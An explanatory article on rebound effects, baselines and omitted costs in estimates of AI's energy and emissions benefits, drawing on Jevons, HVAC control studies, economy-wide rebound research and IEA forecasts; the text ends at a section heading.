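# Rebound effects and omitted costs in claims about the net benefits of AI

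## What a claim of net benefit counts and what it leaves out

Companies, governments and researchers use artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the electricity needed to cool a building, the fuel needed to deliver a parcel, or the hours needed to write a report. People usually estimate the total savings by multiplying what an AI system is measured or assumed to save on a single task by the number of tasks, treating everything else as unchanged. The result is the *first-order benefit*. The *net benefit* is what remains after subtracting the system's own consumption, the work of supervising it, the costs to other people, and the extra activity that follows when something becomes cheaper. Economists call the loss from that extra activity the *rebound effect*. The idea goes back to the nineteenth century, when William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose as engines and furnaces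 used coal more efficiently.

Take an AI controller that cuts a building's heating and cooling energy by about 10%. The figure is realistic. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025), in *Energy and AI*, describes a Swedish municipal company with over 600 schools that saved around 10% of its electricity with a system that reads nearly 10,000 sensors and resets heating and ventilation every 15 minutes. Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. From cases of this kind the IEA scales up to more than 300 terawatt-hours of electricity saved worldwide in 2035. Before anyone can say that total energy use falls, however, they need to know:

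- which energy the percentage refers to, and how much of the total that is
- how much the building would have used without the AI system
- whether energy use rose just outside the metered area
- whether people responded to lower bills by heating more, or by buying other things that take energy
- how much energy the sensors, servers and computation took
- what installation, supervision and repair cost
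- whether the estimate missed any benefits.

*AI-powered HVAC in educational buildings* (Paccou and Roussilhe, 2024), the study behind the IEA's Swedish example, puts heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) at 35–65% of a building's energy use. A 10% cut in HVAC energy therefore saves 3.5–6.5% of the building's total. Heat and electricity use can also change by different amounts. Schneider Electric, which sells building controls and employs Paccou, reports in *Using AI to optimize HVAC systems in buildings* that after about five winter months, the schools' electricity use was down 15% and their heating energy was down 4%.

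### Baseline and system boundary

Every saving is a difference from a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the AI system. Nobody can observe the same building in the same winter under two controllers, so researchers estimate the baseline. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers covering 206 field tests of advanced heating and cooling control. Some teams measured the baseline by running the old controller in the same building at another time and adjusting for the weather. Others simulated it with a computer model of the building under the old controller. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 17% with measured baselines and 23% with simulated ones. The reviewers suspect this is because building models often err by about as much as the 10–20%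 savings they are used to measure, and because researchers tune the models by hand. The gap is only suggestive, since just 14 of the commercial tests used simulated baselines, too few for a reliable statistical comparison.

The measured benefit also depends on what the AI system is compared with. At the two commercial sites, the baseline was heuristic (rule-based) controllers from the building-management company Trane, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The same system would probably have shown a larger benefit over a badly programmed thermostat, but any competent reprogramming would have produced part of that benefit.

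The *system boundary* of an estimate determines which costs and effects it includes. In the review by Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, average reported energy savings were 27% in tests that controlled only part of a commercial building and 13% in tests that controlled a whole one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). This is probably because when a controller lets one conference room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their radiators have to supply more heat. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, found that 46 of the 80 papers on commercial buildings described tests that controlled less than the whole building, and that none of the 46 explicitly accounted for this heat when reporting savings.

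They also worked out the size of the error. For one controlled zone with one neighbour, and energy prices that change slowly,

overstatement ÷ true saving = α₁₂ ÷ α₁₀

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the two zones and α₁₀ how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. If heat crosses the inner wall twice as easily as the outer one, the true saving is a third of the reported one. For a room with no outside wall at all, α₁₀ is zero and the whole reported saving is fictitious.

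A simulated winter in a two-storey house in Indiana puts money on this. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, placed the ground floor under predictive control and left the upper floor on its usual setting. With a heat pump and a tariff that varied by time of day, the ground floor's heating bill fell from $350 to $247, while the upper floor's rose from $731 to $771. An estimate for the ground floor alone would claim $103; the house saved $62. Under a flat tariff the corresponding figures were $83 and $29. The extra heating upstairs is an *omitted cost*: a real cost of deployment outside the estimate's boundary. (These are savings in dollars. Under the varying tariff most of the saving came from moving consumption to cheaper hours, which need not reduce energy use at all.)

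The house saved money in every simulated case. Omitting a cost makes an estimate of net benefit too high by the size of that cost, but the net benefit may still be positive. The cost may be small, and the estimate may also have left out benefits. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues discarded tests with simulated baselines, tests of small parts of buildings and tests shorter than a week. The remaining 53 tests had average energy savings of 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. Ninety of the 104 papers tested model predictive control, which plans ahead using forecasts and a model of the building and need not involve machine learning. These averages are therefore only a rough guide to AI control, although the measurement problems are the same for both kinds of control.

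Energy savings were only part of the gain in the Swedish schools. According to KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, energy consumption fell while the average indoor temperature rose by one degree and error reports fell by 23%. The old system would presumably have needed even more energy to keep the rooms that warm, so comparing energy use before and after understates what the new system achieved.

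### Rebound

The rebound effect is the share of an expected saving that disappears because people or firms respond to the lower cost:

rebound = (expected saving − saving after the response) ÷ expected saving

If engineers expect to save 10,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy, but people respond to lower bills by using more and only 8,000 MWh is saved, rebound is 20%. Economists distinguish three levels of rebound. *Direct rebound* is more use of the service that became cheaper, as when a school starts heating its sports hall in the evening. *Indirect rebound* comes from spending the saved money on other things that take energy, such as a coach trip. *Economy-wide rebound* comes from changes in prices and growth when many firms need less energy for each unit of output. Goods become cheaper, incomes rise, and people buy more overall.

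When rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises. Energy economists call this *backfire*, also known as the Jevons paradox. In the simplest case, it requires a *price elasticity of demand* above 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%. The IEA warns in *AI and climate change* that rebound could cancel the savings from AI applications, for instance if driverless cars draw passengers away from public transport.

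Rebound can have benefits, such as a warmer classroom for children, and it is a loss only in an account that measures energy, emissions or hours. Rebound is also easy to subtract twice. Readings from a meter that runs for a year after installation already reflect longer heating hours, so an estimate based on them needs no further deduction for direct rebound. The readings don't include indirect rebound, which happens elsewhere.

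### AI's own footprint and the cost of running it

AI systems consume resources in both training and use. *Training* is the computation that sets a model's internal parameters from data. *Inference* is the computation each time someone uses the trained model. Providers of language models count and price use in *tokens*, pieces of text of about three quarters of an English word. Electricity for computing is only part of the footprint. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, also includes raw materials, chip manufacture, data-centre construction, the water used in operation, and disposal. A *life-cycle assessment* adds up the impacts of all these stages. Companies sometimes weigh these impacts against their products' *avoided emissions*, meaning emissions that the products are said to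 have prevented elsewhere. Estimates of avoided emissions, like estimates of energy savings, depend on the baseline used.

Labour and installation costs are harder to find in the literature. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues reviewed report the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discuss the difficulties involved. *Commercial building HVAC demand flexibility with model predictive control* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2025) concludes that it is still hard to tell whether the energy savings in a particular building justify the cost of the control system.

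### The ledger

All of these entries fit into one account:

**Net benefit = (saving per task × tasks covered) − rebound − AI's own footprint − checking, rework and transition costs − costs to third parties + benefits the first estimate also missed**

Every entry has to be in the same unit and cover the same period. The table fills in the account twice, using only invented numbers.

| Entry | Energy, MWh a year | Working time, hours a month |
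|---|---|---|
| Saving per task × tasks covered | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 |
| Rebound | −2,000 | −400 |
| AI's own footprint | −500 | −50 |
| Checking, rework and transition | −300 | −450 |
| Costs to third parties | −1,200 | −250 |
| Benefits missed at first | +400 | +100 |
| **Net benefit** | **+6,400** | **−50** |

The energy column uses a hypothetical example of 100 office buildings that each save 100 MWh a year, or 10,000 MWh in total. Occupants heat for longer and owners spend the money saved, which offsets 2,000 MWh of the savings. Sensors and servers use 500 MWh, and service visits and spare parts use 300 MWh. Neighbouring premises with their own meters lose 1,200 MWh of heat through shared walls. The software also detects faulty valves, which saves another 400 MWh that nobody had thought to count.

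The second column gives figures for a hypothetical firm that writes 1,000 reports a month. Each report takes three hours without AI and two with it. Because reports are now easier to produce, managers order 200 more, which take 400 hours. Administering the software takes 50 hours. Staff spend 300 hours checking all 1,200 reports (a quarter of an hour each), 100 hours rewriting the faulty ones and 50 hours attending courses. Clients lose 250 hours to errors that the checks miss. New employees can now look things up in the reports, which saves their colleagues 100 hours of answering questions.

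The numbers are invented, so the signs of the two results are not evidence about AI, but the arithmetic holds generally. In the energy column, the other entries come to −1,600 MWh, so total use would rise once rebound passed 84%, well below the 100% at which backfire begins. In the working-time column, rebound is only 40%, and the result is negative because of checking, rework and the clients' lost hours. The *activity expansion*, which is the growth in the number of reports, is 20%. It differs from the 40% rebound because each extra report uses up two of the hours saved. The firm also has 200 more reports than before, but we can't tell from an account in hours whether they are worth 50 hours.

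### How rebound entered the debate on AI and the environment

Much of the argument about AI's environmental impact has concerned the first-order benefit and AI's own footprint. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025), by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, made rebound the centre of the discussion. It argues that both sides look mainly at direct effects and that more efficient hardware and models will not by themselves reduce environmental harm. The paper credits Kaack and colleagues with initial work on AI's indirect effects and adapts its classification from older research on digital technology.

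They list eight kinds of indirect effect under three themes. The material effects are substitution (AI-generated images replace artwork), changes in the use of space (data centres grow while devices shrink) and scale (larger operations can need less per unit). The economic effects are direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound. The social and behavioural effects are induction, such as targeted advertising that leads people to buy more, and time rebound, such as when a household robot frees an afternoon that its owner may spend shopping or travelling. The list is wider than rebound as defined above, and some entries can reduce harm. Their example of an economy-wide effect is the long-term power contracts through which AI companies help finance new renewable energy. They also cite Google data in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%.

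Luccioni and colleagues base their argument on a review of other people's work. They measure no rebound themselves, and the evidence they gather for direct rebound is thin. They note that the chip company NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million graphics processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although the hardware had become more efficient. Backfire could explain that increase, but so could a rise in demand that had little to do with efficiency, for example because the models had become more useful. Without a baseline, nobody can tell which explanation is right. The authors concede part of this, citing criticism that the Jevons paradox oversimplifies cause and effect and recalling that alarming forecasts of computing's energy use in the early 2000s did not come true.

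A year later Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, still found that the debate rarely considers rebound. They add the example of oil and gas, where industry analysts expect AI and digitalisation to cut production costs by 10–20%, which can raise demand for the fuel. (Their "first-order impact" is AI's own footprint, not the first-order benefit in the ledger.) The review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) finds that research on systemic effects such as rebound is limited and mostly conceptual. It also finds that many studies of whether AI improves firms' environmental performance rely on indirect proxies for AI use and leave the causal mechanism poorly understood.

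## When efficiency lowers total use and when it raises it

Rebound may cancel only part of an expected saving, or it may exceed the saving and raise total use. Economists have argued since the age of steam about which outcome is more common, and most of their measurements come from cars, heating and household appliances.

### Jevons on coal

In the 1860s many people in Britain expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make the country's coal last longer. Jevons (1865), in *The Coal Question*, called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that these gains in efficiency were increasing coal consumption.

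Jevons's main example is the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable. The profits attract capital, new furnaces open, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons admitted that this might not happen within every trade, but he expected growth in one trade to stimulate others and raise their coal use. Economists would now call the effect within a trade direct rebound and the effect across trades economy-wide rebound.

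The same thing happened with steam engines. Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so, in Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". In less than a century, engineers increased the work done by a bushel of coal ten- or fifteenfold, and steam power spread from flooded mines to most of British industry.

From the beginning, Jevons applied his paradox only to industry. He made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total, because he thought most of the coal families saved would stay in the ground.

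*The Coal Question* reports that in the Scottish iron trade, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount, and total coal consumption rose tenfold. A little algebra helps show how much of that rise was due to efficiency.

### The condition for backfire

Suppose a machine becomes k times as efficient, so that each unit of a service, such as a mile of driving, uses 1/k as much of a resource as before. Suppose also that the resource is the only cost and its price stays the same.

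1. The price of the service falls to 1/k of its former level.
2. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant e, people use k^e times as much of the service.
3. Each unit needs 1/k as much of the resource, so total resource use changes by the factor k^e × 1/k = k^(e−1).

When e is below 1, this factor is smaller than 1 and total use falls. When e is above 1, total use rises, which is backfire. An engineer who ignores the response expects to save 1 − 1/k of the resource, but the real saving is 1 − k^(e−1). The share that is lost is

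rebound = (k^(e−1) − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

If efficiency doubles and e is 0.3, use falls by 38% instead of the expected 50%, and rebound is 23%. If efficiency improves tenfold and e is 1.1, use rises by 26%, and rebound is 129%.

The formula simplifies to (k^e − 1) ÷ (k − 1), where k^e − 1 is the activity expansion. In the invented ledger for report writing, the time per report fell from three hours to two, so k was 1.5. An activity expansion of 20% meant a rebound of 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%.

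For small efficiency improvements, rebound is almost equal to the elasticity, and most researchers use this approximation. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, give the example of drivers whose distance driven has an elasticity of 0.1 with respect to fuel cost. If their cars become 10% more efficient, their fuel use falls by about 9%.

For efficiency alone to explain the Scottish figures, the elasticity of demand for iron would have to be about 3, or higher once the other costs of making iron are counted. Railways and a growing population also needed iron, so efficiency probably caused only part of the increase. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that in 1936 John Maynard Keynes found the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated".

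### Cost share and saturation

In practice the resource is usually only part of the cost of a service. If it makes up a share s of the price and the other costs stay the same, resource use changes by the factor

[(1 − s) + s/k]^(−e) ÷ k

If efficiency doubles and the price elasticity of demand for the service is 1.5, resource use rises by 41% when the resource is the whole cost of the service. When the resource is a tenth of the cost, the price of the service falls by only 5%, people use 8% more of it, and resource use falls by 46%. For small improvements, total resource use rises (backfire) only if the elasticity multiplied by the resource's share of the cost (e × s) is greater than 1. If the resource makes up a tenth of the cost, the elasticity would have to be above 10.

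A US field trial of washing machines shows how little efficiency can raise use when energy is a small share of a service's cost. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), a review of more than 500 studies and reports for the UK Energy Research Centre, describes the trial, which Davis analysed. After researchers had monitored their old machines for two months, the 98 participants received new ones that used 48% less energy per wash. They then washed only 5.6% more clothes by weight, and part of that increase came from savings on water and detergent. Davis estimated that people's own time makes up 80–90% of the cost of doing laundry, so using less electricity hardly lowers the total.

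Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running an AI model, but many improvements in AI efficiency save chip time as well, so rebound may be larger than electricity's share of the cost suggests. If a program produces an answer in half the computing time, the provider needs half as much electricity and half as many chips for each answer.

Suppose electricity is 10% of the cost of an answer and chips are 80%. A change that halves only the electricity lowers the cost by 5%, while a program that halves the computing time lowers it by 45%. If providers pass these savings on to customers and the elasticity is 1.5, electricity use falls by 46% in the first case and rises by 23% in the second. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos (2007), in *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect*, argue that rebound need not be small even when energy is a small part of total costs, if the same technology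 also saves other inputs.

Fuel's share of a service's cost shrinks as fuel efficiency improves. If fuel is initially half the cost and the price elasticity of demand for the service is 3, doubling efficiency raises fuel use by 19%. A tenfold improvement leaves fuel use 40% below where it started, because fuel is then only about 9% of the price and further savings barely make the service cheaper.

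Elasticity can also fall, because people eventually have as much of a service as they want. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect rebound from better heating to decline quickly once rooms are warmer than 22°C. Poorer households are usually further from that point. Sorrell reports a Canadian survey of 440 households in which rebound for household energy use averaged 47% in low-income groups and 29% in high-income groups.

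Jevons also saw that any single use of coal would reach a limit, since nobody could keep doubling the length of the railways forever. He hoped growth would continue through new uses, which *The Coal Question* describes as unlimited. Similarly, a firm needs only so many meeting summaries, but cheaper AI models also make it worthwhile to do tasks that nobody would have paid for before. A low elasticity of demand measured on existing tasks would not capture this growth.

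### Khazzoom, Brookes and Saunders

The question returned after the oil crises of the 1970s, when governments began to set efficiency standards for cars and appliances. Khazzoom (1980), in *Economic Implications of Mandated Efficiency in Standards for Household Appliances*, objected that officials derived the savings "mechanically" by assuming that a 1% gain in efficiency would cut energy demand by 1%. Khazzoom argued that people would use the improved appliances more and buy additional ones. The paper concluded that indiscriminate standards would backfire, but that selective standards combined with higher prices could work.

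Besen and Johnson (1981), in *Economic implications of mandated efficiency standards for household appliances*, replied that a mandatory standard raises the combined cost of buying and running an appliance. People would then want less of the service, and each unit of it would take less energy, so energy use would have to fall. Their argument holds if buyers had already chosen the appliance with the lowest lifetime cost. If they had overlooked a cheaper one, a standard can lower the total cost and produce rebound.

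Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, 2015) draw a related distinction between a "zero-cost breakthrough", which improves efficiency and changes nothing else, and an improvement brought about by policy, which may also make the product more expensive or change its size. Confusing the two can lead to overestimates of rebound. AI companies mostly improve efficiency to cut their own costs, without any mandate, so cheaper AI is closer to the zero-cost case, where the full price reduction can reach users.

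Len Brookes made a broader claim about whole economies in *Energy Efficiency and The Greenhouse Effect* (1990). He wrote that people had known for at least 125 years that more efficient energy use goes together with higher total consumption. Analysts often estimate energy savings by calculating how much energy today's economy would use at past levels of efficiency. One argument for Brookes's claim is that this baseline is impossible if the economy could not have grown to its present size without the efficiency gains. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos consider this a serious argument but find Brookes's evidence only suggestive. Much of it concerns the switch to better kinds of energy, especially electricity, and a factory that replaces steam with electric motors gains much more than fuel efficiency.

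The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate holds that, if energy prices stay fixed, efficiency gains raise energy consumption above what it would otherwise have been. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, tested it with production functions, which are formulas for how much an economy can produce from given amounts of energy, labour and capital.

The widely used Cobb–Douglas function shows how backfire can follow from the choice of formula. It implies that firms always spend the same share of the value of their output on energy, so if the price of energy is fixed, energy use rises and falls in proportion to output. Better efficiency raises output and therefore energy use. With an energy share of 5%, and labour and capital held constant, doubling efficiency raises energy use by about 3.7%, a rebound of 107%.

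Other production functions produce different results. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the differences to how easily firms can replace labour, capital and materials with energy, with easier replacement leading to a larger rebound. Saunders described the analysis as "by no means proving the postulate", though it made the postulate harder to dismiss. The models assume, among other things, that technology is free and that everyone who wants a job has one.

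Saunders also found that making labour or capital more efficient raises energy use. An AI system that saves working hours can therefore increase energy use through economic growth, even if its servers use almost no energy.

Sorrell and Dimitropoulos found no strong evidence that all cost-effective efficiency improvements backfire by raising total energy use. They consider backfire more likely when producers adopt general-purpose technologies, such as steam engines and electric motors, at an early stage. It is less likely for dedicated efficiency measures such as insulation. Language models resemble general-purpose technologies in how widely firms can use them, while an AI controller for a heating system is more like insulation.

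### What researchers have measured for households

The best evidence is on direct rebound in rich countries. The table gives Sorrell's long-run estimates for the mostly rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Service | Studies | Confidence | Best guess | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a private car | 17 | High | 10–30% | 5–87% |
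| Heating the home | 9 | Medium | 10–30% | 1.4–60% |
| Cooling the home | 2 | Low | 1–26% | 1–26% |
| Other household services | 3 | Low | below 20% | 0–49% |

The highest figure for cars, 87%, is probably an overestimate, because it measures the response to maintenance and tyre costs as well as fuel. Small and van Dender made one of the most careful estimates, using data on driving, fuel use and vehicle numbers in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1961 to 2001. They accounted for the possibility that people may buy efficient cars because they expect to drive a lot, which would otherwise make efficiency appear to cause more driving than it does. They found a rebound of 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997–2001, the long-run figure was only 10.7%, although part of that decline depends on a statistically weak result.

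Many studies measure how people respond to energy prices and assume they respond the same way to efficiency, which can exaggerate rebound. A study cited by Sorrell found that UK energy demand fell five times as much after the price rises of the late 1970s as it rose when prices collapsed in the mid-1980s. An efficiency gain resembles a fall in price, so an elasticity estimated mainly from rising prices will be too high. Gillingham and colleagues add that drivers may notice fuel prices more than fuel efficiency, though the evidence is mixed and some studies find the opposite.

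Other gaps make the estimates too low. Studies of driving usually count miles but leave out people who buy heavier cars, and few studies count households that buy air conditioning for the first time because it has become affordable.

For household heating in rich countries, the savings in a forecast that ignores people's responses should therefore be cut by up to about a third, which still leaves a benefit. These figures apply poorly to most uses of AI, because firms are important buyers of AI and Sorrell found almost no statistical evidence on direct rebound among producers. They also apply poorly to people whose needs are far from met. In one Indian village, a government programme gave households solar lamps to replace kerosene. Daily lighting rose from two hours to four, and direct rebound was about 50%. The households also sold the spare kerosene or burned it for cooking, so the programme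 saved no energy overall.

### Why economy-wide estimates disagree

Indirect and economy-wide effects add to direct rebound. Sorrell concluded that economy-wide rebound is at least 10% and often higher, with several modelling studies estimating more than 50%. Brockway and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed a larger body of research and concluded that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. By contrast, Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire but considered economy-wide rebound poorly understood, particularly where efficiency leads to further innovation and growth.

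Estimates of the rebound effect vary widely even within one country. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) lists earlier estimates for the United States of 13%, about 100% and 104.3%. The studies differ in both the years they cover and the methods they use.

Some researchers estimate rebound with computable general equilibrium models, which simulate an economy using equations for households and industries that buy from and sell to one another. They raise efficiency in the model and compare the result with a run without the change. In one such study, a 5% efficiency improvement across UK industry led to a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% after about 25 years. A Spanish study found a long-run rebound of 87%. These results depend heavily on assumptions about how easily firms and consumers switch between goods, and such models usually also assume perfect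 competition.

Other researchers infer rebound from historical data. They don't have to assume how consumers and firms behave, but they do have to find the efficiency gains in the data, which is hard because no statistical office records efficiency for a whole economy. Santetti used US figures from December 1976 to December 2024 for energy use, economic activity and the price of crude oil. The statistical model predicts energy use from recent values of all three. When energy use falls unexpectedly and the other variables don't explain the fall, Santetti counts this as an efficiency gain. Rebound after i months is then

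1 − (fall that remains after i months ÷ initial fall)

In most periods, the rebound effect came close to 100% after about three years. After a shock in July 1990, the central estimates from the monthly data exceeded 100% from the third year on. Bruns and colleagues (2021), using a related method on data for 1973–2016, had found a rebound of about 100% after four years.

These results may overstate rebound for two reasons. First, a mild winter or a temporary factory closure can also lower energy use for a while, and if the model doesn't explain the dip, the return to normal looks like complete rebound. Second, before the analysis, Santetti removed the long-term trend from energy use with a filter that compares each value with a forecast from earlier data, typically from two years before. A permanent fall in energy use eventually becomes part of that forecast and disappears from the filtered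 series, so some of the apparent rebound may come from the filter.

Studies also differ in which improvements they consider. Some assume that efficiency costs nothing, while others include the investment needed. Some count only energy efficiency, while others add the gains in labour and capital that often come with it. An estimate from one kind of study is therefore a poor guide to another. These differences don't justify assuming zero rebound, which Sorrell considered unlikely under any circumstances. A claim that omits economy-wide rebound is probably too high, though nobody can yet say with confidence by how much.

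### Data centres from 2010 to 2018

Computing is a useful test because its efficiency has improved much faster than that of cars or boilers. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) calculates the electricity use of data centres worldwide from the number and type of their servers, storage devices and network equipment. It estimates that use rose about 6%, from 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 205 in 2018, while the amount of computing, measured in running workloads, grew by 550%.

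Electricity use per workload fell to about a sixth because servers became more efficient, operators ran more workloads on each server, and much of the work moved from small server rooms to large data centres that needed less energy for cooling.

If the whole increase in computing had been a response to this efficiency, the formula would give an elasticity of about 1.03, just above the threshold for backfire. But smartphones and video streaming would have raised demand anyway, and hardware was also becoming cheaper, so the response to energy efficiency was probably weaker and rebound was probably below 100%. These years show that computing can grow enormously while electricity use stays nearly constant. They are less useful for predicting AI's electricity use, partly because work can be moved out of inefficient server rooms only once.

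### The same condition for jobs

The derivation works for labour too. If workers become k times as productive and wages are the whole cost, total hours in the industry change by a factor of k^(e−1). Jevons used labour to explain his argument about coal. He argued that machinery puts people out of work for the moment, but that cheaper products can raise demand enough to increase employment. His example was the seamstress, who he said often earned more after the sewing machine arrived.

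In *Automation and Jobs*, James Bessen (2019) tested this idea on two centuries of data from the US textile, steel and car industries. Over the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because cloth had been expensive and people bought far more when it became cheaper. Once most people had as much cloth as they wanted, demand no longer kept up with rising productivity, and employment fell. Employment in steel followed a similar path.

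Whether AI cuts jobs in an industry therefore depends partly on how much more of its product people want at a lower price. Radiologists are now the usual present-day example. The calculation applies only if people still do some of the work. If an AI system takes over the whole job, extra demand creates no work for the people who used to do it. The calculation also concerns the industry's total hours, and the people who lose their jobs first may not be the ones hired later.

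### Whether extra use is a loss

People drive further or heat more rooms because they want to. Gillingham and colleagues argue that rebound therefore benefits consumers, and can reduce overall welfare only if the extra consumption harms others by more than the consumers gain. The Indian lamp programme saved no energy. Its main result was that villagers had twice as many hours of better light, which kerosene use alone does not show.

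Extra use can lower total welfare when users don't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the price of a service falls from 10 cents per unit to 5. The additional units are worth between 5 and 10 cents to their buyers, perhaps 7.5 on average, for an average gain of 2.5 cents each. If each also causes 4 cents of unpriced pollution damage, the extra use lowers total welfare by 1.5 cents per unit. The efficiency gain may still be worth having, because it also makes every existing unit cheaper and probably cleaner.

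Rebound is thus a poor measure of whether a technology does more good than harm, but it does show whether a claimed reduction in energy use or emissions is true. If a company says its AI system cut emissions by 1,000 tonnes and rebound offset part of that cut, the figure is wrong even if the additional services are valuable.

### Carbon prices and caps

A carbon price charges for some of the damage that energy prices leave out, and it can also limit rebound by offsetting the fall in the cost of the service. If a heating system becomes 10% more efficient, a 10% rise in the price of fuel keeps the cost of a warm room the same, so the household has no new reason to heat more. To offset a tenfold efficiency gain, the energy price would have to rise tenfold. Sorrell points out that a carbon price must keep rising as incomes grow and efficiency improves, just to stop emissions from increasing.

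Offsetting rebound across the whole economy may require a much higher price. In an Austrian model that Santetti describes, a 10% improvement in the efficiency of households' fossil fuel use led to a rebound of 65%, of which only 8–12 percentage points were direct. Cancelling it required a 43% tax on fossil fuels, probably because the tax also had to make up for the energy in the other things households bought with their savings.

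Under an emissions cap, the government issues a fixed number of permits, which companies can trade. As long as the cap is binding, extra electricity demand from rebound inside the system raises the price of permits but not total emissions.

When emissions from power stations are capped and permits can be traded, efficiency alone can't lower total emissions under the cap. If an AI controller reduces the electricity used by an office block, the power station needs fewer permits and another company can buy the spare ones. Total emissions fall only if the government tightens the cap or cancels those permits. An estimate that counts the full reduction at the office block as avoided emissions is therefore too high by up to the whole amount, even if the building's electricity saving is real and its occupants don't change their behaviour.

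## Forecasts of the energy and emissions AI will save

Global forecasts of AI's climate benefits usually scale up savings from individual companies and buildings, or assume that AI will speed up the spread of cleaner technologies. The best-known forecasts put the emissions savings at 1,400 to 5,400 million tonnes (Mt) a year, compared with the roughly 35,000 Mt of carbon dioxide (CO2) released by burning fuel in 2024. None of these forecasts subtracts rebound effects, and all of them assume that people will use AI to cut emissions much more widely than they do now.

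### The IEA's 1,400 million tonnes

The IEA's April 2025 estimate is based on its Widespread Adoption Case, a scenario in which industry, transport and building owners take up existing AI applications. The agency estimates that, in typical cases, optimised heating and cooling saves around 10% of energy in buildings with a management system, better routes and driving make vehicles 5–10% more efficient, and a better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient. It puts the total emissions saving across the sectors that use energy at 1,400 Mt of CO2 in 2035. This figure excludes breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as a cheaper battery.

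The IEA measures the reduction from AI against the emissions it expects in 2035. *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (Axios, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the reduction equals around 5% of energy-related emissions in that year. This implies a baseline of roughly 28,000 Mt, which is below today's level, so the forecast probably excludes reductions that would happen without AI.

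The IEA acknowledges that uptake is the weak point. It sees "no momentum" towards adoption on this scale and warns that the effect could be marginal even in 2035 unless governments and companies remove barriers such as missing data, equipment and skills. It also warns about rebound but doesn't subtract any from its estimate of the savings.

The IEA then compares the 1,400 Mt with data-centre emissions and finds the savings four times as large in its main projection. This sets a favourable scenario for the savings against an expected outcome for the emissions. Suppose instead that uptake reaches half the assumed level and rebound is 30%:

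1,400 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 490 Mt

In a 2026 update, the IEA expects data centres to emit around 350 Mt in 2035, which would leave a net saving of 140 Mt. The table repeats the calculation for other values. A rebound of 30% is at the upper end of the best estimates for household heating, while 60% is closer to what Brockway and colleagues found for whole economies.

| Uptake, relative to the IEA's scenario | No rebound | 30% rebound | 60% rebound |
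|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +1,050 Mt | +630 Mt | +210 Mt |
| Half | +350 Mt | +140 Mt | −70 Mt |
| A quarter | 0 Mt | −105 Mt | −210 Mt |

The IEA said in a video presentation that, under the right conditions, AI's emissions savings would far outweigh data-centre emissions even with rebound (quoted in Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*). At full uptake, the savings exceed those emissions until rebound reaches 75%. At half uptake the limit is 50%, and at a quarter the savings only equal the emissions even without rebound.

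These results overstate AI's emissions in one respect, because the 350 Mt covers everything data centres do, including video streaming and file storage. Data centres already emit about 180 Mt a year. Attributing only the expected growth of 170 Mt to AI makes every cell in the table positive except the one at the bottom right. However, the 350 Mt includes only emissions from electricity, not from manufacturing chips or constructing buildings.

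The 2026 update also estimates that well-documented AI applications could save over 13 exajoules (EJ) of energy by 2035, about 3,600 terawatt-hours, if companies and governments overcome the barriers to wider use. That is 3% of global final energy consumption (the energy delivered to users). The two IEA figures probably cover many of the same applications, so they shouldn't be added together. The IEA again doesn't present the saving as a net result, and it separately estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%.

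Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, and less than half of energy demand falls under policies that promote AI in the energy sector.

### Stern and colleagues on three sectors

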